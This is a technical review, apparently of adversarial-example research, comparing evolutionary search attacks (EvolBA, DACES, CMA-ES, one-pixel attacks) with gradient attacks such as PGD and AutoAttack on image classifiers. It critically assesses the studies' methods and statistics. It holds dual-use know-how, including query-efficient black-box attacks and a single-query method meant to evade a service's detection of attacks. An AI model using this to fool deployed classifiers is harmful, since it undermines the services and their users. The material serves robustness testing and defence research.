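2. It adds up the steps that led to misclassified images and subtracts those that led to correctly classified ones, with weights that depend on rank. The result points into the misclassified region.
3. It moves the mean in that direction, and halves the step until the new point is misclassified.
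4. It goes back towards the original in a straight line, using 26 rounds of binary search to find where the label changes. If the new boundary point is no closer than the old one, it tries shorter steps.

Each generation takes at least 144 queries, so a budget of 30,000 allows about 200 generations. The search covers all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 photograph. Even if the boundary were perfectly flat, an equally weighted average of 117 such steps would point about 89 degrees away from its normal. As in NES, progress depends on small useful components adding up over many generations.

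The table gives the mean L2 distance over 50 ImageNet images after 30,000 queries. HopSkipJump is a popular label-only attack that also estimates the normal from random samples. The version with a fractal start replaces the original photograph's fine detail with that of a computer-generated fractal, and starts from the resulting image instead of from random noise.

| Network | EvolBA | EvolBA, fractal start | HopSkipJump | Boundary Attack |
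|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 3.09 | 2.94 | 3.28 | 3.86 |
| ResNet-50 | 3.52 | 3.62 | 3.07 | 4.28 |
| Inception-v3 | 1.85 | 1.82 | 31.48 | 2.05 |
| ViT | 3.08 | 3.08 | 3.37 | 3.65 |

A distance of 3 is equivalent to changing every value by about 2/255. EvolBA beat the Boundary Attack on all four networks and HopSkipJump on three, but its lead over HopSkipJump was small except on Inception-v3. HopSkipJump did so poorly there that it probably got stuck on many of the images, and a median would have shown how typical this was. The fractal start helps most early in the search. On VGG-19, it cut the distance after 2,000 queries from 20.30 to 16.16.

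The learned covariance again seems to contribute little. In a preliminary test on ten images, Tajima and Ono raised the learning rate of the rank-μ update from about 0.00009 to 0.1. The distribution hardly changes during a run at the low rate but can change completely at the high rate. The mean distance fell only from 2.37 to 2.19, and some rates in between gave worse results than the lowest.

### Widening the search from the original image

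The DACES method from *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (Duwe, Münz and Hoos, 2026) starts its search at the photograph itself. Random noise is a poor starting point because it lies far from the photograph. DACES is a diagonal CMA-ES with 23 candidates per generation, and on ImageNet it searches over a coarse grid of tiles.

Near the original image, every candidate usually keeps the correct label and gets the same penalty. Only distance then affects their ranking, so the search favours the smallest perturbations and contracts towards the original, where it finds no misclassified images. DACES avoids this by keeping the mean at the original and multiplying the step size by about 1.5 per generation until the batch contains misclassified images. On ResNet-50 this took at most three generations.

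DACES also saves queries by computing the distances before querying the network, since only the closest candidates have much influence on the update. At first, it queries only the closest candidate in each generation. Once the network has classified one of these correctly, DACES queries the six closest, and when most of the six are correctly classified, it queries all 23. It ranks unqueried candidates as if they were misclassified, which can add a few useless ones to the average, but a version with 21 candidates completed 80% more generations on the same query budget.

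The next table gives median L2 distances over 200 ImageNet images. The (1+1)-CMA-ES is Dong and colleagues' method. CGBA estimates the normal and then searches along a semicircle.

| Network | DACES, 10,000 queries | (1+1)-CMA-ES, 10,000 | DACES, 30,000 | (1+1)-CMA-ES, 30,000 | HopSkipJump, 30,000 | CGBA, 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.63 | 2.81 | 1.25 | 1.36 | 1.48 | 4.36 |
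| ResNet-101 | 1.62 | 2.95 | 1.18 | 1.48 | 1.56 | 5.86 |
| VGG-16 | 1.84 | 2.24 | 1.45 | 1.07 | 1.29 | 0.70 |
| ViT | 3.18 | 6.01 | 2.25 | 2.30 | 2.63 | 1.10 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 3.09 | 5.41 | 1.73 | 2.49 | 3.42 | 2.29 |

DACES was well ahead of the (1+1)-CMA-ES after 10,000 queries. By 30,000, the gap had almost closed on the ordinary ResNet-50 and ViT, and the (1+1)-CMA-ES was ahead on VGG-16. Much of DACES's advantage therefore comes from reaching small perturbations sooner. Its coarse tiles may also limit how small it can make the final perturbation. CGBA was the best attack on VGG-16 and ViT but the worst on both ordinary ResNets, so the shape of a network's decision boundary seems to matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

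These medians can't be compared directly with EvolBA's means, but both studies compared their attack with HopSkipJump on ResNet-50 at 30,000 queries. DACES's final distance was 16% smaller than HopSkipJump's, while EvolBA's was 15% larger. This suggests that DACES is the better attack on that network, though the comparison is rough because the studies used different images and summary statistics.

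On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, DACES came third behind CGBA and HopSkipJump, averaged over the four networks and the whole query budget. This does not support the abstract's claim that DACES had the best average performance across networks on both ImageNet and CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-100, Duwe and colleagues searched all 3,072 values instead of a coarse grid, which may have slowed DACES down.

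DACES runs quickly because a graphics processor can evaluate a batch of its candidates at once. Its ImageNet attacks took 25 seconds on average, compared with 75 for CGBA and 301 for the (1+1)-CMA-ES, which tries one candidate at a time.

### Letting people judge similarity

All of these attacks minimise L2 distance, which only approximates how different two images look. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar let people judge this instead. Their program blacks out every candidate that the network still classifies correctly, so participants choose only among misclassified images.

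The number of rounds needed depends on the number of variables. For changes to individual pixels, the runs shown in the paper took 100 or 180 rounds, with a participant choosing two of four images in each round. Three rounds were enough when the search varied only three numbers, which darkened the red, green and blue channels of the whole image.

To check whether people agree with one another, the researchers asked 20 participants to choose the five closest images from sets of up to 20. By the paper's measure, individual choices differed from the group average by 0.73 images, while a ranking by the sum of the pixel changes differed from it by 1.18. People agreed with one another more than with this ranking, but by less than half an image. Agreement is also more likely when a set contains few misclassified images to choose from.

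The same study attacked handwritten-digit networks trained to withstand L-infinity perturbations. On the network trained for an ε of 0.1, the perceptual search succeeded on 73.3% of images, while a single gradient step of size 0.1 succeeded on 10%. But the search had no L-infinity limit, and counted an attack as successful if people could still recognise the digit. The result shows that the network fails on other images that people read easily, but doesn't contradict its resistance to changes of up to 0.1.

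### An average over many images

A universal attack looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that maximises

F(δ) = (1/N) Σ L(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ),

where L is the cross-entropy on image xᵢ with correct label yᵢ, and N is the number of images. Scoring 150 candidates on 40,000 images would take 6 million queries per generation. The search therefore scores each candidate on a random sample of B images, which adds an error with standard deviation s/√B, where s measures how much the loss varies between images.

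Suppose that candidate A has a true average loss of 2.0 and candidate B one of 1.8, and that s is 1.5 for both. If each candidate gets its own random images and the errors are roughly normal, the better one ranks first this often:

| Images per candidate | A ranks ahead of B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 20 | 66% |
| 500 | 98% |

If two candidate perturbations are each tested on one image, and the images are different, ranking them by loss is little better than chance. Testing both on the same images helps, because an image that is easy to misclassify raises both losses. If the two losses have a correlation of 0.9, one shared image compares the candidates as precisely as ten separate images for each. But a search that keeps using the same few images may find a perturbation that works only on them.

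Ranking the candidates keeps one confidently misclassified image from dominating a step, but a candidate can still rank first because its image was easy to misclassify. Telling whether the top candidate is good requires testing each candidate on more images or testing all candidates on the same ones.

### Querying each image once

A service could detect an ordinary black-box attack by looking for thousands of nearly identical images. To avoid this, the attack in *You Only Query Once* (Willmott, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) submits each image only once. CMA-ES draws 150 candidate perturbations per generation and, in the untargeted attacks, scores each on a single image that no other candidate uses, which is the noisiest way to score them.

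This is workable because the search is small and the population is large. On ImageNet, a candidate is a pattern of 3 × 3 pixels repeated across the whole photograph, which takes only 27 numbers. With Hansen's default settings and this batch size, CMA-ES could replace 63% of the covariance matrix in about 11 generations, and the 40,000 available images allow 266 generations. With a large population, the errors from candidates that score well by chance partly cancel in the average.

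Willmott and colleagues also tested an attack that estimates a gradient by querying each image twice, with a mirrored pair of perturbations. Because both queries use the same image, its difficulty largely cancels out. The table gives the share of held-out images, among those the network originally classified correctly, that each perturbation caused it to misclassify. Values are medians of five runs.

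| Network | ε | One query, CMA-ES (%) | Two queries, estimated gradient (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 0.3 | 83.6 | 90.3 |
| CIFAR-10 network | 16/255 | 74.1 | 75.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.05 | 67.45 | 71.45 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.05 | 60.95 | 64.62 |
| VGG-16 | 0.05 | 67.45 | 76.87 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.05 | 72.39 | 64.08 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.05 | 21.95 | 45.77 |

The two-query attack did better on every network except DenseNet-161. On ImageNet it also searched a larger space of 192 variables, so the paired queries may not explain the whole difference.

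On MNIST the search clearly improved the perturbation, since the success rate of CMA-ES rose from 15.1% after 500 images to 83.6% after 60,000. For ImageNet the paper gives only final results and no random patterns for comparison. Random tiled noise can fool many convolutional networks at an ε of 0.05, so it is unclear how much of the 60% to 70% comes from the search.

In its last step, the program returns the candidate with the highest loss in the final generation, although that loss comes from a single image. The mean of the CMA-ES distribution would probably be a safer choice because it draws on many images.

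Noise is a much greater obstacle in targeted attacks. To make ResNet-50 label images as "ocarina", Willmott and colleagues raised the population to 500 and scored each candidate on 20 images. After 40 million queries, the perturbation worked on 20.57% of images. That many queries would have cost about $96,000 at Clarifai's price, and they call the number impractical. The two-query attack reached 44.45% with a tenth as many queries. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of CMA-ES ranged from 2.57% for the target "airplane" to 71.17% for "bird".

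### Keeping the same images for four generations

Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, use a genetic algorithm, which combines existing perturbations and randomly alters some of their values. "Float-coded" means that these values are decimals instead of whole numbers. Each of the 50 candidates covers the entire photograph. The fitness to maximise is

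error rate − λ · max(0, ‖δ‖₂ − limit),

where λ sets the size of the penalty, and the limit falls from 85 to 35 during the run. The search can therefore begin with strong perturbations and make them fainter later.

Wang and colleagues evaluated all candidates in a generation on the same 64 images. At first, they replaced the images every generation, but a perturbation that did well on one batch often failed on the next, and the search made no stable progress. They then kept each batch for four generations, which gave the population time to adapt.

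The run lasted 64 generations, or about 205,000 queries, and used only GoogLeNet, a predecessor of Inception-v3. The table shows ImageNet accuracy in percent.

| Network | Clean images | Perturbed images |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.8 | 40.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 30.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1 | 58.2 |

The perturbation worked better on ResNet-50 than on the network used to find it. Its mean squared change was below 50 on a 0–255 scale, equivalent to less than about 7/255 per value, though single values could change by more. An earlier genetic algorithm with whole-number values reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy to 44.6% after 1,408 generations, with a mean squared change of 394.

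Wang and colleagues' search made the perturbation fainter while the error rate stayed roughly the same. The perturbation's L2 norm, measured on the networks' rescaled inputs, fell from about 110 to 40. Wang and colleagues say that the attack also became more effective, because the error rate rose from 0.5156 in the first generation to 0.5469 in the last. On a batch of 64, that is a rise from 33 errors to 35. The standard error of each rate is about 6 percentage points, and the two batches contained different images, so the rise is no evidence of a stronger attack.

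Neither study measures how much a gradient-based universal perturbation would lower the same networks' accuracy within the same budget. Willmott and colleagues give the white-box formula, a PGD step that uses the gradient averaged over a batch of images. With this formula, each image provides a slope for every pixel value, whereas in the one-query search it provides a single noisy score.

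## How evolutionary search compares with gradient-based attacks

A gradient attack gets far more information from each evaluation of the network than an evolution strategy does, so on most networks it is stronger and needs less computation. Evolutionary search does better mainly where the gradients are misleading, or where researchers ran the gradient attack with too few steps, poor starting points or an unsuitable loss.

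### One gradient step or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, changes the image once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)).

Here L is the loss, usually cross-entropy, for an image x with correct label y. The sign function replaces each slope in the gradient ∇L with +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were linear, no other perturbation within the L-infinity budget would raise it more.

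The slopes of a real network change as the image changes, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y))).

1. The attack starts from the original image or from a random point within the budget.
2. It computes the gradient at the current image.
3. It moves every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
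4. The projection Π returns each value to within ε of the original, and to the range from 0 to 1.
5. The attack repeats steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. Many tests also restart it from several random points and count a success if any run succeeds.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made PGD the standard method both for testing networks and for adversarial training.

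### A linear example

Suppose the attacker wants to raise a score that is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, and the weights are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. FGSM raises the score by

ε Σ|wᵢ| ≈ ε × 3,072 × √(2/π) ≈ 2,451ε.

With random signs, the contributions mostly cancel. The change in the score then averages zero, with a standard deviation of

ε√(Σwᵢ²) ≈ ε√3,072 ≈ 55.4ε.

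The gradient-sign perturbation therefore moves the score about 44 times as far as a typical random one. For an ε of 8/255, it moves the score by 76.9, compared with 1.7 for the random one. The best of 10,000 random patterns would typically raise the score by only 6.7.

The gap is smaller on real images, where random tiles have more effect than independent random pixels and a single gradient step usually achieves less than the linear calculation predicts.

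### The cost of a gradient in queries

A backward pass computes all 3,072 slopes together. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) counts it as equivalent to two forward passes, so one PGD step is equivalent to three. A query takes only one forward pass, but it gives the search a single fitness value.

The simplest way to recover the gradient from queries is to change one pixel value at a time by a small amount h:

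slope for value i ≈ (L(x + heᵢ) − L(x)) / h,

where eᵢ is 1 for value i and 0 elsewhere. This finite-difference method needs one query for the original image and one for each value, or n + 1 in total. That is 3,073 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 268,204 for a 299 × 299 photograph. Twenty steps of PGD on CIFAR-10 would take 61,460 queries, compared with the equivalent of 60 forward passes when the attacker has the weights.

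*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) describes an attack called SPSA, which changes all values at once. It draws a list v of random signs and estimates the gradient from two queries:

ĝ = v · (L(x + hv) − L(x − hv)) / (2h).

If the loss is linear with slopes gᵢ, the estimate for value i is

gᵢ + vᵢ Σ gⱼvⱼ, summed over all j other than i.

The sum is noise from the other 3,071 values and is typically about 55 times as large as the slope. Averaging N such estimates divides the noise by √N, so reducing it to the size of a typical slope takes about 3,072 pairs, or 6,144 queries. In the linear example, a perturbation that follows the signs of this average has about 71% of the effect of FGSM.

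Finite differences need half as many queries as random directions to achieve the full effect, but random directions give useful results sooner. With 50 queries, finite differences measure 49 slopes and achieve 1.6% of the full effect, while 25 random pairs achieve about 9%. NES and CMA-ES also vary all their variables at once, which helps explain how they can fool an undefended network with far fewer queries than they would need to measure its gradient.

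### An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network

Meunier and colleagues also compared search with PGD on a defended network, a large residual network they had trained on PGD perturbations of up to 8/256. They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the same limit on perturbation size. Each search could use up to 20,000 queries per image, while PGD took 20 steps of 1/256. In the table, 32 tiles per side means that the search varied every pixel separately.

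| Attack | Success (%) | Average queries, successes |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 36 | – |
| Moon and colleagues' local search | 42 | 1,130 |
| CMA-ES, 20 tiles per side | 40.2 | 1,676 |
| CMA-ES, 32 tiles per side | 40.2 | 2,311 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES, 32 tiles per side | 34.7 | 1,379 |
| Cauchy (1+1)-ES, 32 tiles per side | 31.7 | 1,865 |

CMA-ES beat PGD by about 4 percentage points, and the local search beat PGD by 6. Meunier and colleagues describe the PGD result as the state of the art for white-box attacks, but there is good reason to think this PGD run was too weak.

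First, the PGD attack used little computation. CMA-ES with 20 tiles per side averaged about 12,600 queries per image, including failures, which is as much computation as 210 runs of the 20-step PGD. The paper does not mention any restarts. PGD's steps were also small compared with the perturbation budget. A pixel value that moves in the wrong direction from the original image reaches its limit after 8 steps and would need 16 more to reach the opposite limit.

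Results for a similar network also suggest that gradients can do better. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested the CIFAR-10 network from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* with an ε of 8/255. The gradient attack, an improved PGD, changed the label of 48.6% of the images that the network had classified correctly. Square Attack changed 39.1%, which is close to Meunier and colleagues' results for CMA-ES and the local search.

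The improved version, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε. When progress stalls, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image found so far. Changing the loss lowered accuracy more than changing the step size. With cross-entropy loss, automatic step sizes reduced average robust accuracy across 43 networks only from 54.84% to 54.00%. Replacing cross-entropy with a loss based on differences between class scores reduced it further to 48.53%.

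Meunier and colleagues trained their own network, so it could still be unusual. Running PGD on it with this loss, more steps and many restarts would show whether evolutionary search still has any advantage.

### The MNIST challenge

Search does better in a longer-running comparison. *MNIST challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) invited researchers to attack an adversarially trained digit classifier with an ε of 0.3. The table combines the challenge's white-box leaderboard with the consensus-based optimization result from Roith and colleagues. It lists compute in forward passes per image, counting each gradient step as three.

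| Attack | Robust accuracy (%) | Maximum cost |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.36 | 3 |
| PGD, 100 steps, one start | 92.52 | 300 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | 89.62 | 15,000 |
| Consensus-based optimization | 88.53 | 1,000,000 |
| Square Attack, 50 restarts | 88.25 | 1,000,000 |
| PGD with more varied starting points | 88.13 | – |
| Guided Local Attack | 88.00 | – |

Roith and colleagues conclude that consensus-based optimization can beat gradient-based methods here. It lowered accuracy about one percentage point further than PGD with 50 restarts, but used up to 67 times as much computation. PGD with better starting points beats both searches, and Guided Local Attack, the best white-box attack on the list, does slightly better still. The 89.62% accuracy under PGD with 50 restarts therefore reflects a weakness of that run rather than a limit of gradient attacks.

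More computation only partly explains the searches' success. Croce and Hein found that a single 5,000-query run of Square Attack, a simple search, reduced robust accuracy on the MNIST network to 88.56%. This was lower than the accuracy under standard PGD with 50 restarts, and it took a third of the computation.

The large budget is probably one reason. An ε of 0.3 is almost ten times the usual 8/255, so the gradient at the starting image may poorly predict the loss at the edge of the budget. PGD can then get stuck in an unpromising region, which would explain why restarts and varied starting points helped it so much.

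### Gradient masking

Some networks mislead gradient attacks much more severely. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* uses the term gradient masking for defences that lack gradients useful for finding adversarial examples. Seven defences at ICLR 2018 relied on this effect.

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019) proposed a defence that masks gradients on purpose. In each layer, the network keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values the network keeps, which affects later layers. The loss is therefore roughly flat over tiny regions, with jumps between them. A gradient describes the slope within the current region but not the jumps.

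The defence's reported robust accuracy was 52.4%. In Croce and Hein's tests, the best gradient attack reduced accuracy to 32.34%, and one gradient attack changed no labels. Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44% with 5,000 queries. Here, as on networks that round their inputs, a search can detect jumps that the gradient misses.

A gradient attack adapted to the defence lowered accuracy even further. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, first ran PGD for 400 steps and saw the loss fluctuate instead of rising steadily. To smooth out the fluctuations, they then averaged the gradients at 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each step. 100 steps of this attack reduced the adversarially trained version's accuracy to 0.16%.

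Square Attack therefore exposed the masking but still greatly overestimated the network's robustness. It also used far less computation than the averaged attack, which needs about 2 million gradients per image. Tramèr and colleagues had suggested that estimating gradients from queries should work too, but *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that they did not test a query-based attack on this defence.

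Masking can also occur by accident, and not every gradient-free attack overcomes it. Andriushchenko and colleagues took an MNIST network trained to resist L-infinity perturbations and attacked it with L2 perturbations of size up to 2.5. Robust accuracy was 69.2% under PGD with one start, 36.0% with 100 starts, and 2.4% under a single run of Square Attack. Under three other black-box attacks it was 32.4%, 75.8% and 94.9%. These differences show that the choice of gradient-free optimizer can matter a great deal, although *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* considers it relatively unimportant.

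### AutoAttack and current tests

An attacker with the weights can also query the network, so white-box access should never make an attack weaker. If PGD leaves a higher robust accuracy than a gradient-free search, either the PGD run was inadequate or the network's gradients are masked. Researchers should therefore run both kinds of attack and count an image as robust only if it withstands every attack.

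Croce and Hein turned this rule into AutoAttack, the sequence of four attacks that the RobustBench leaderboard uses:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with a different loss, aimed in turn at each of the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.
3. FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
4. Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

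The second part uses a different loss because the gradient of cross-entropy can vanish. When the network gives the correct class a probability extremely close to 1, the computer rounds the gradient to zero. A network can cause this simply by multiplying its logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, by a large constant, which changes none of its labels. The alternative loss for an untargeted attack is

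−(z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit),

where z_y is the correct class's logit. The constant cancels out in this fraction. The targeted version that AutoAttack uses works in a similar way.

The table gives robust accuracy in percent for each of AutoAttack's four attacks and for all four together. The first and last networks come from Madry and colleagues, the second from Atzmon and colleagues, and the third from Pang and colleagues.

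| Network | Clean | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, logit ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry, CIFAR-10 | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Atzmon, CIFAR-10 | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
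| Madry, MNIST | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |

On the Atzmon and Pang networks, Square Attack looks much stronger than PGD when PGD uses cross-entropy, but PGD is stronger when it uses the logit ratio. Across 28 CIFAR-10 networks with L-infinity budgets, Square Attack did better than PGD with cross-entropy on seven, but it beat the best of the three gradient attacks only on k-winners-take-all. On all nine MNIST networks, it was the best attack or tied for best.

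Search can also fail badly when used alone. One of the CIFAR-10 networks kept 71.43% robust accuracy under Square Attack, but only 0.53% under PGD with the logit ratio loss. For most of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, Square Attack adds little to the combined result and is mainly useful as a check for gradient masking.

AutoAttack is still a common test in 2026. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports results for FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack, but not CMA-ES. The only gradient-free search among these is Square Attack, which is part of AutoAttack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) tests a network with random internal states, using a version of AutoAttack that averages over the randomness. It also runs PGD with five restarts and between 10 and 100 steps, which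 helps to show whether a longer attack would find more failures.

As of April 2026, the top network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, up from 66.56% for the leader in 2021. Its robustness still lowers its clean accuracy, which is 93.68%, compared with 99.44% for an undefended CIFAR-10 reference network in *VanillaBench* (2026).

Even AutoAttack can miss failures. The second network on the leaderboard had 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but an adapted version of Auto-PGD, which used a smooth approximation in place of an operation that is hard to differentiate, reduced this to 73.10%. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from adaptive attacks and ranks networks by their lowest known robust accuracy.

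### Attacks transferred from a substitute network

Transfer attacks use gradients from a substitute network and need no queries to the target during the search, but they are often weak. On the MNIST challenge, PGD on a public copy with the same architecture and adversarial training left the target with 97.79% accuracy, less than one point below its clean accuracy. Attacking three independently trained copies together reduced the target's accuracy to 93.54%, and the best transfer attack, which used a generator network, lowered it to 92.76%.

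Roith and colleagues list the 92.76% beside their own figure as the result of the winning closed-box attack of 2017. The two results are not directly comparable, because the challenge kept the weights secret and accepted finished sets of images, while their consensus-based optimization method could query the target up to a million times per image.

Tramèr and colleagues say that networks with the same architecture can develop very different internal representations if they are trained from different starting weights. They estimate that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. A failed transfer attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness. The black-box tests in the k-winners-take-all paper relied on transfer attacks, so they did not reveal the weakness that Square Attack found.

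### Using gradients to guide a search

An attack can combine gradients with search, particularly when it may change only a few pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that gradients poorly predict the effect of a full change to one pixel. The correlations between predicted and actual effects were 0.10 to 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 networks and −0.21 to 0.04 on ImageNet networks.

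The gradient was more useful for choosing a colour once the attack had chosen a pixel. On the same CIFAR-10 networks, the gradient's signs matched the best of the eight extreme colours in 26% to 36% of cases, compared with the 12.5% expected by chance.

The paper's attack, GRS, therefore uses gradients only to propose changes. It favours pixels that rank highly by gradient, though not always the top ones, and sets their colours from the gradient's signs. It then evaluates the changed image and keeps the change only if the loss improves, as a (1+1)-ES would.

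A simple model in the paper shows why keeping only improvements matters. Suppose 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are useful, and an attack changes 20 pixels and succeeds only if at least 10 of them are useful. If the gradients are uninformative, a gradient-based attack that accepts every step has about a one in 70 million chance of succeeding at each step. A random search that keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps on average.

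Neither approach was best on every real network. On CIFAR-10 networks trained against sparse PGD, a version of PGD that changes only a few pixels, that same attack left 75% to 84% of images correctly classified, while the random search Sparse-RS left only 35% to 61%. On an ImageNet transformer with a budget of 50 pixels, sparse PGD was the stronger attack, leaving 30.5% correctly classified compared with 40.3% for Sparse-RS.

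In 17 of 18 tests, GRS beat or came within one percentage point of the combined result of two sparse PGD attacks and Sparse-RS. It used the equivalent of 30,000 forward passes per image, while the combination used up to 70,000. When GRS accepted every suggested change without checking the actual loss, it left 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points more images correctly classified, so it needed the check even with good gradients.

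### Fine patterns and coarse ones

Attacks with the same L-infinity budget can produce perturbations that look different. FGSM and PGD compute a direction for each pixel value separately, which allows very fine patterns. CMA-ES with tiles produces blocks of uniform change, and Square Attack produces stripes and overlapping squares.

Coarse patterns worked less well against Meunier and colleagues' defended CIFAR-10 network. CMA-ES succeeded on 30.4% of images with 10 tiles per side and 40.2% with 20. The coarser grid has only 300 variables, so 20,000 queries should be enough to search it fairly thoroughly. The successful perturbations for about a tenth of the images therefore probably needed finer detail than that grid allowed. Changing every pixel separately brought no further gain over 20 tiles per side, but a search over all 3,072 values may have run out of queries.

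## What the searches show about vulnerable places in an image

A successful one-pixel attack proves that setting a particular pixel to a particular colour changes the label. The search tries only a small share of the possible changes, so other positions might work just as well. The position it returns therefore depends on which changes the search tried, as well as on the network and the image.

Chaudhury and Yamasaki conclude from their experiments on training images that "certain vulnerable spatial locations" exist. But on SVHN, a single pixel in a random place lowered accuracy about as much as an evolved one, which gives little reason to think the evolved positions were special.

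### Moving a successful pixel

A more direct test is to move a successful change to another pixel. Vargas and Su ran the one-pixel attack on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and it succeeded on 2,934 of them for LeNet and 1,638 for ResNet. For each success, they applied the same colour change to a random pixel anywhere in the image and, separately, to one of the eight pixels next to the one originally attacked, without searching further.

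| Attack | Share of | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original one-pixel attack | All images | 59% | 33% |
| Same change at a random pixel | Successful attacks | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Same change at an adjacent pixel | Successful attacks | 33.1% | 31.3% |

In the ResNet column, the 33% is a share of all 5,000 images, while the 31.3% is a share of only those where the original attack had worked, so the two can't be compared directly. Moving the pixel by one step made more than two thirds of those successful attacks fail. Attacking the adjacent pixel worked on about 19% of all 5,000 images for LeNet and 10% for ResNet.

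Position matters, since an adjacent pixel was seven times as likely to work as a random one on LeNet and ten times as likely on ResNet. The success rates for random pixels also give a rough idea of how many positions work. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so a rate of 3.1% means the same change works at about 32 positions in the average successfully attacked image, and 4.9% means about 50. Some images probably have hundreds of such positions and others only one. These figures are minimums, because a different colour might work where the original one fails. So two runs of the search on the same image could easily return different pixels.

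### Receptive fields

Vargas and Su attribute the result for adjacent pixels to receptive fields. The receptive field of a network unit is the part of the image that can affect it. With 3 × 3 filters, each pixel away from the border lies in nine windows of the first layer. Two pixels side by side share six of these windows, and two diagonal neighbours share four. Vargas and Su conclude that the weak parts of a network are certain receptive fields, rather than single pixels or neurons.

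Adjacent pixels are more likely to have similar effects when they fall within the same filter windows, but this isn't guaranteed. A filter has a separate weight for each position in its window, so moving the changed pixel usually alters the filter's output. This may be why most of the attacks failed when the changed pixel was moved. Adjacent pixels also tend to lie on the same part of the same object, which could make their effects similar whatever the size of the filters.

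The similar success rates on LeNet and ResNet are weaker support for the receptive-field explanation than Vargas and Su suggest. They call the two networks completely different, and if receptive fields determine the success rate, networks with different receptive fields should have different rates. A better test would train networks that differ only in filter size and measure how quickly the success rate falls as the pixel moves further away. If receptive fields are the vulnerable unit, the rate should fall more slowly with larger filters.

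### How a change spreads through the layers

Vargas and Su also followed the effect of a changed pixel through the network. Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a feature map, a grid of that filter's outputs across the image. A propagation map compares the feature maps for the clean and the perturbed image. For layer i, the two versions are

PMmax = max over k of (F_k − F′_k)

PMavg = (1/n) Σ (F_k − F′_k), summed over k,

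where F_k is the clean feature map of filter k, F′_k is the perturbed one, and n is the number of filters in the layer. The calculation is separate for each position in the grid.

Suppose the differences for three filters at one position are 0.1, −0.8 and 0.3. The formulas give a maximum of 0.3, which misses the largest change, and a mean of −0.13, in which rises and falls partly cancel. With absolute values, the results would be 0.8 and 0.4. Vargas and Su describe the differences as absolute, so their program may well have used absolute values.

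In a successful attack on ResNet, the perturbation's effect began as a small spot and spread until it strongly influenced more than a quarter of the last layer's map. Failed attacks varied more. In one, the effect had almost vanished by the last layer. In another, it spread at least as strongly as in the successful attack and cut the network's confidence from 99% to 52%, but the label stayed the same. In a third, it spread in much the same way, but confidence fell only from 100% to 99%. The average size of the effect was very similar across 318 successful and 682 failed attacks.

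A change can therefore spread widely without changing the label, probably because the network computes its class scores from many features, and large changes in those features may cancel out or affect the competing scores equally. Propagation maps measure the size of each difference but not its effect on the scores. Multiplying each difference by the slope of the margin with respect to that feature would better show which changes matter.

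### Do successful pixels cluster near the centre?

In the averaged propagation maps, successful attacks lie mostly near the centre of the image, while failed ones lie further out and are more evenly spread. Vargas and Su judged this by eye and did not count successes at each position.

The simplest explanation is that photographs usually have their subject in the middle. In *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) separated each image into foreground and background and ran differential evolution (DE) on each part. They used 500 images for each CIFAR-10 network and 420 for each ImageNet network. The table gives the percentage of untargeted one-pixel attacks that succeeded.

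| Network | Dataset | Whole image | Foreground only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Convolutional Network | CIFAR-10 | 12.8 | 11.8 | 6.2 |
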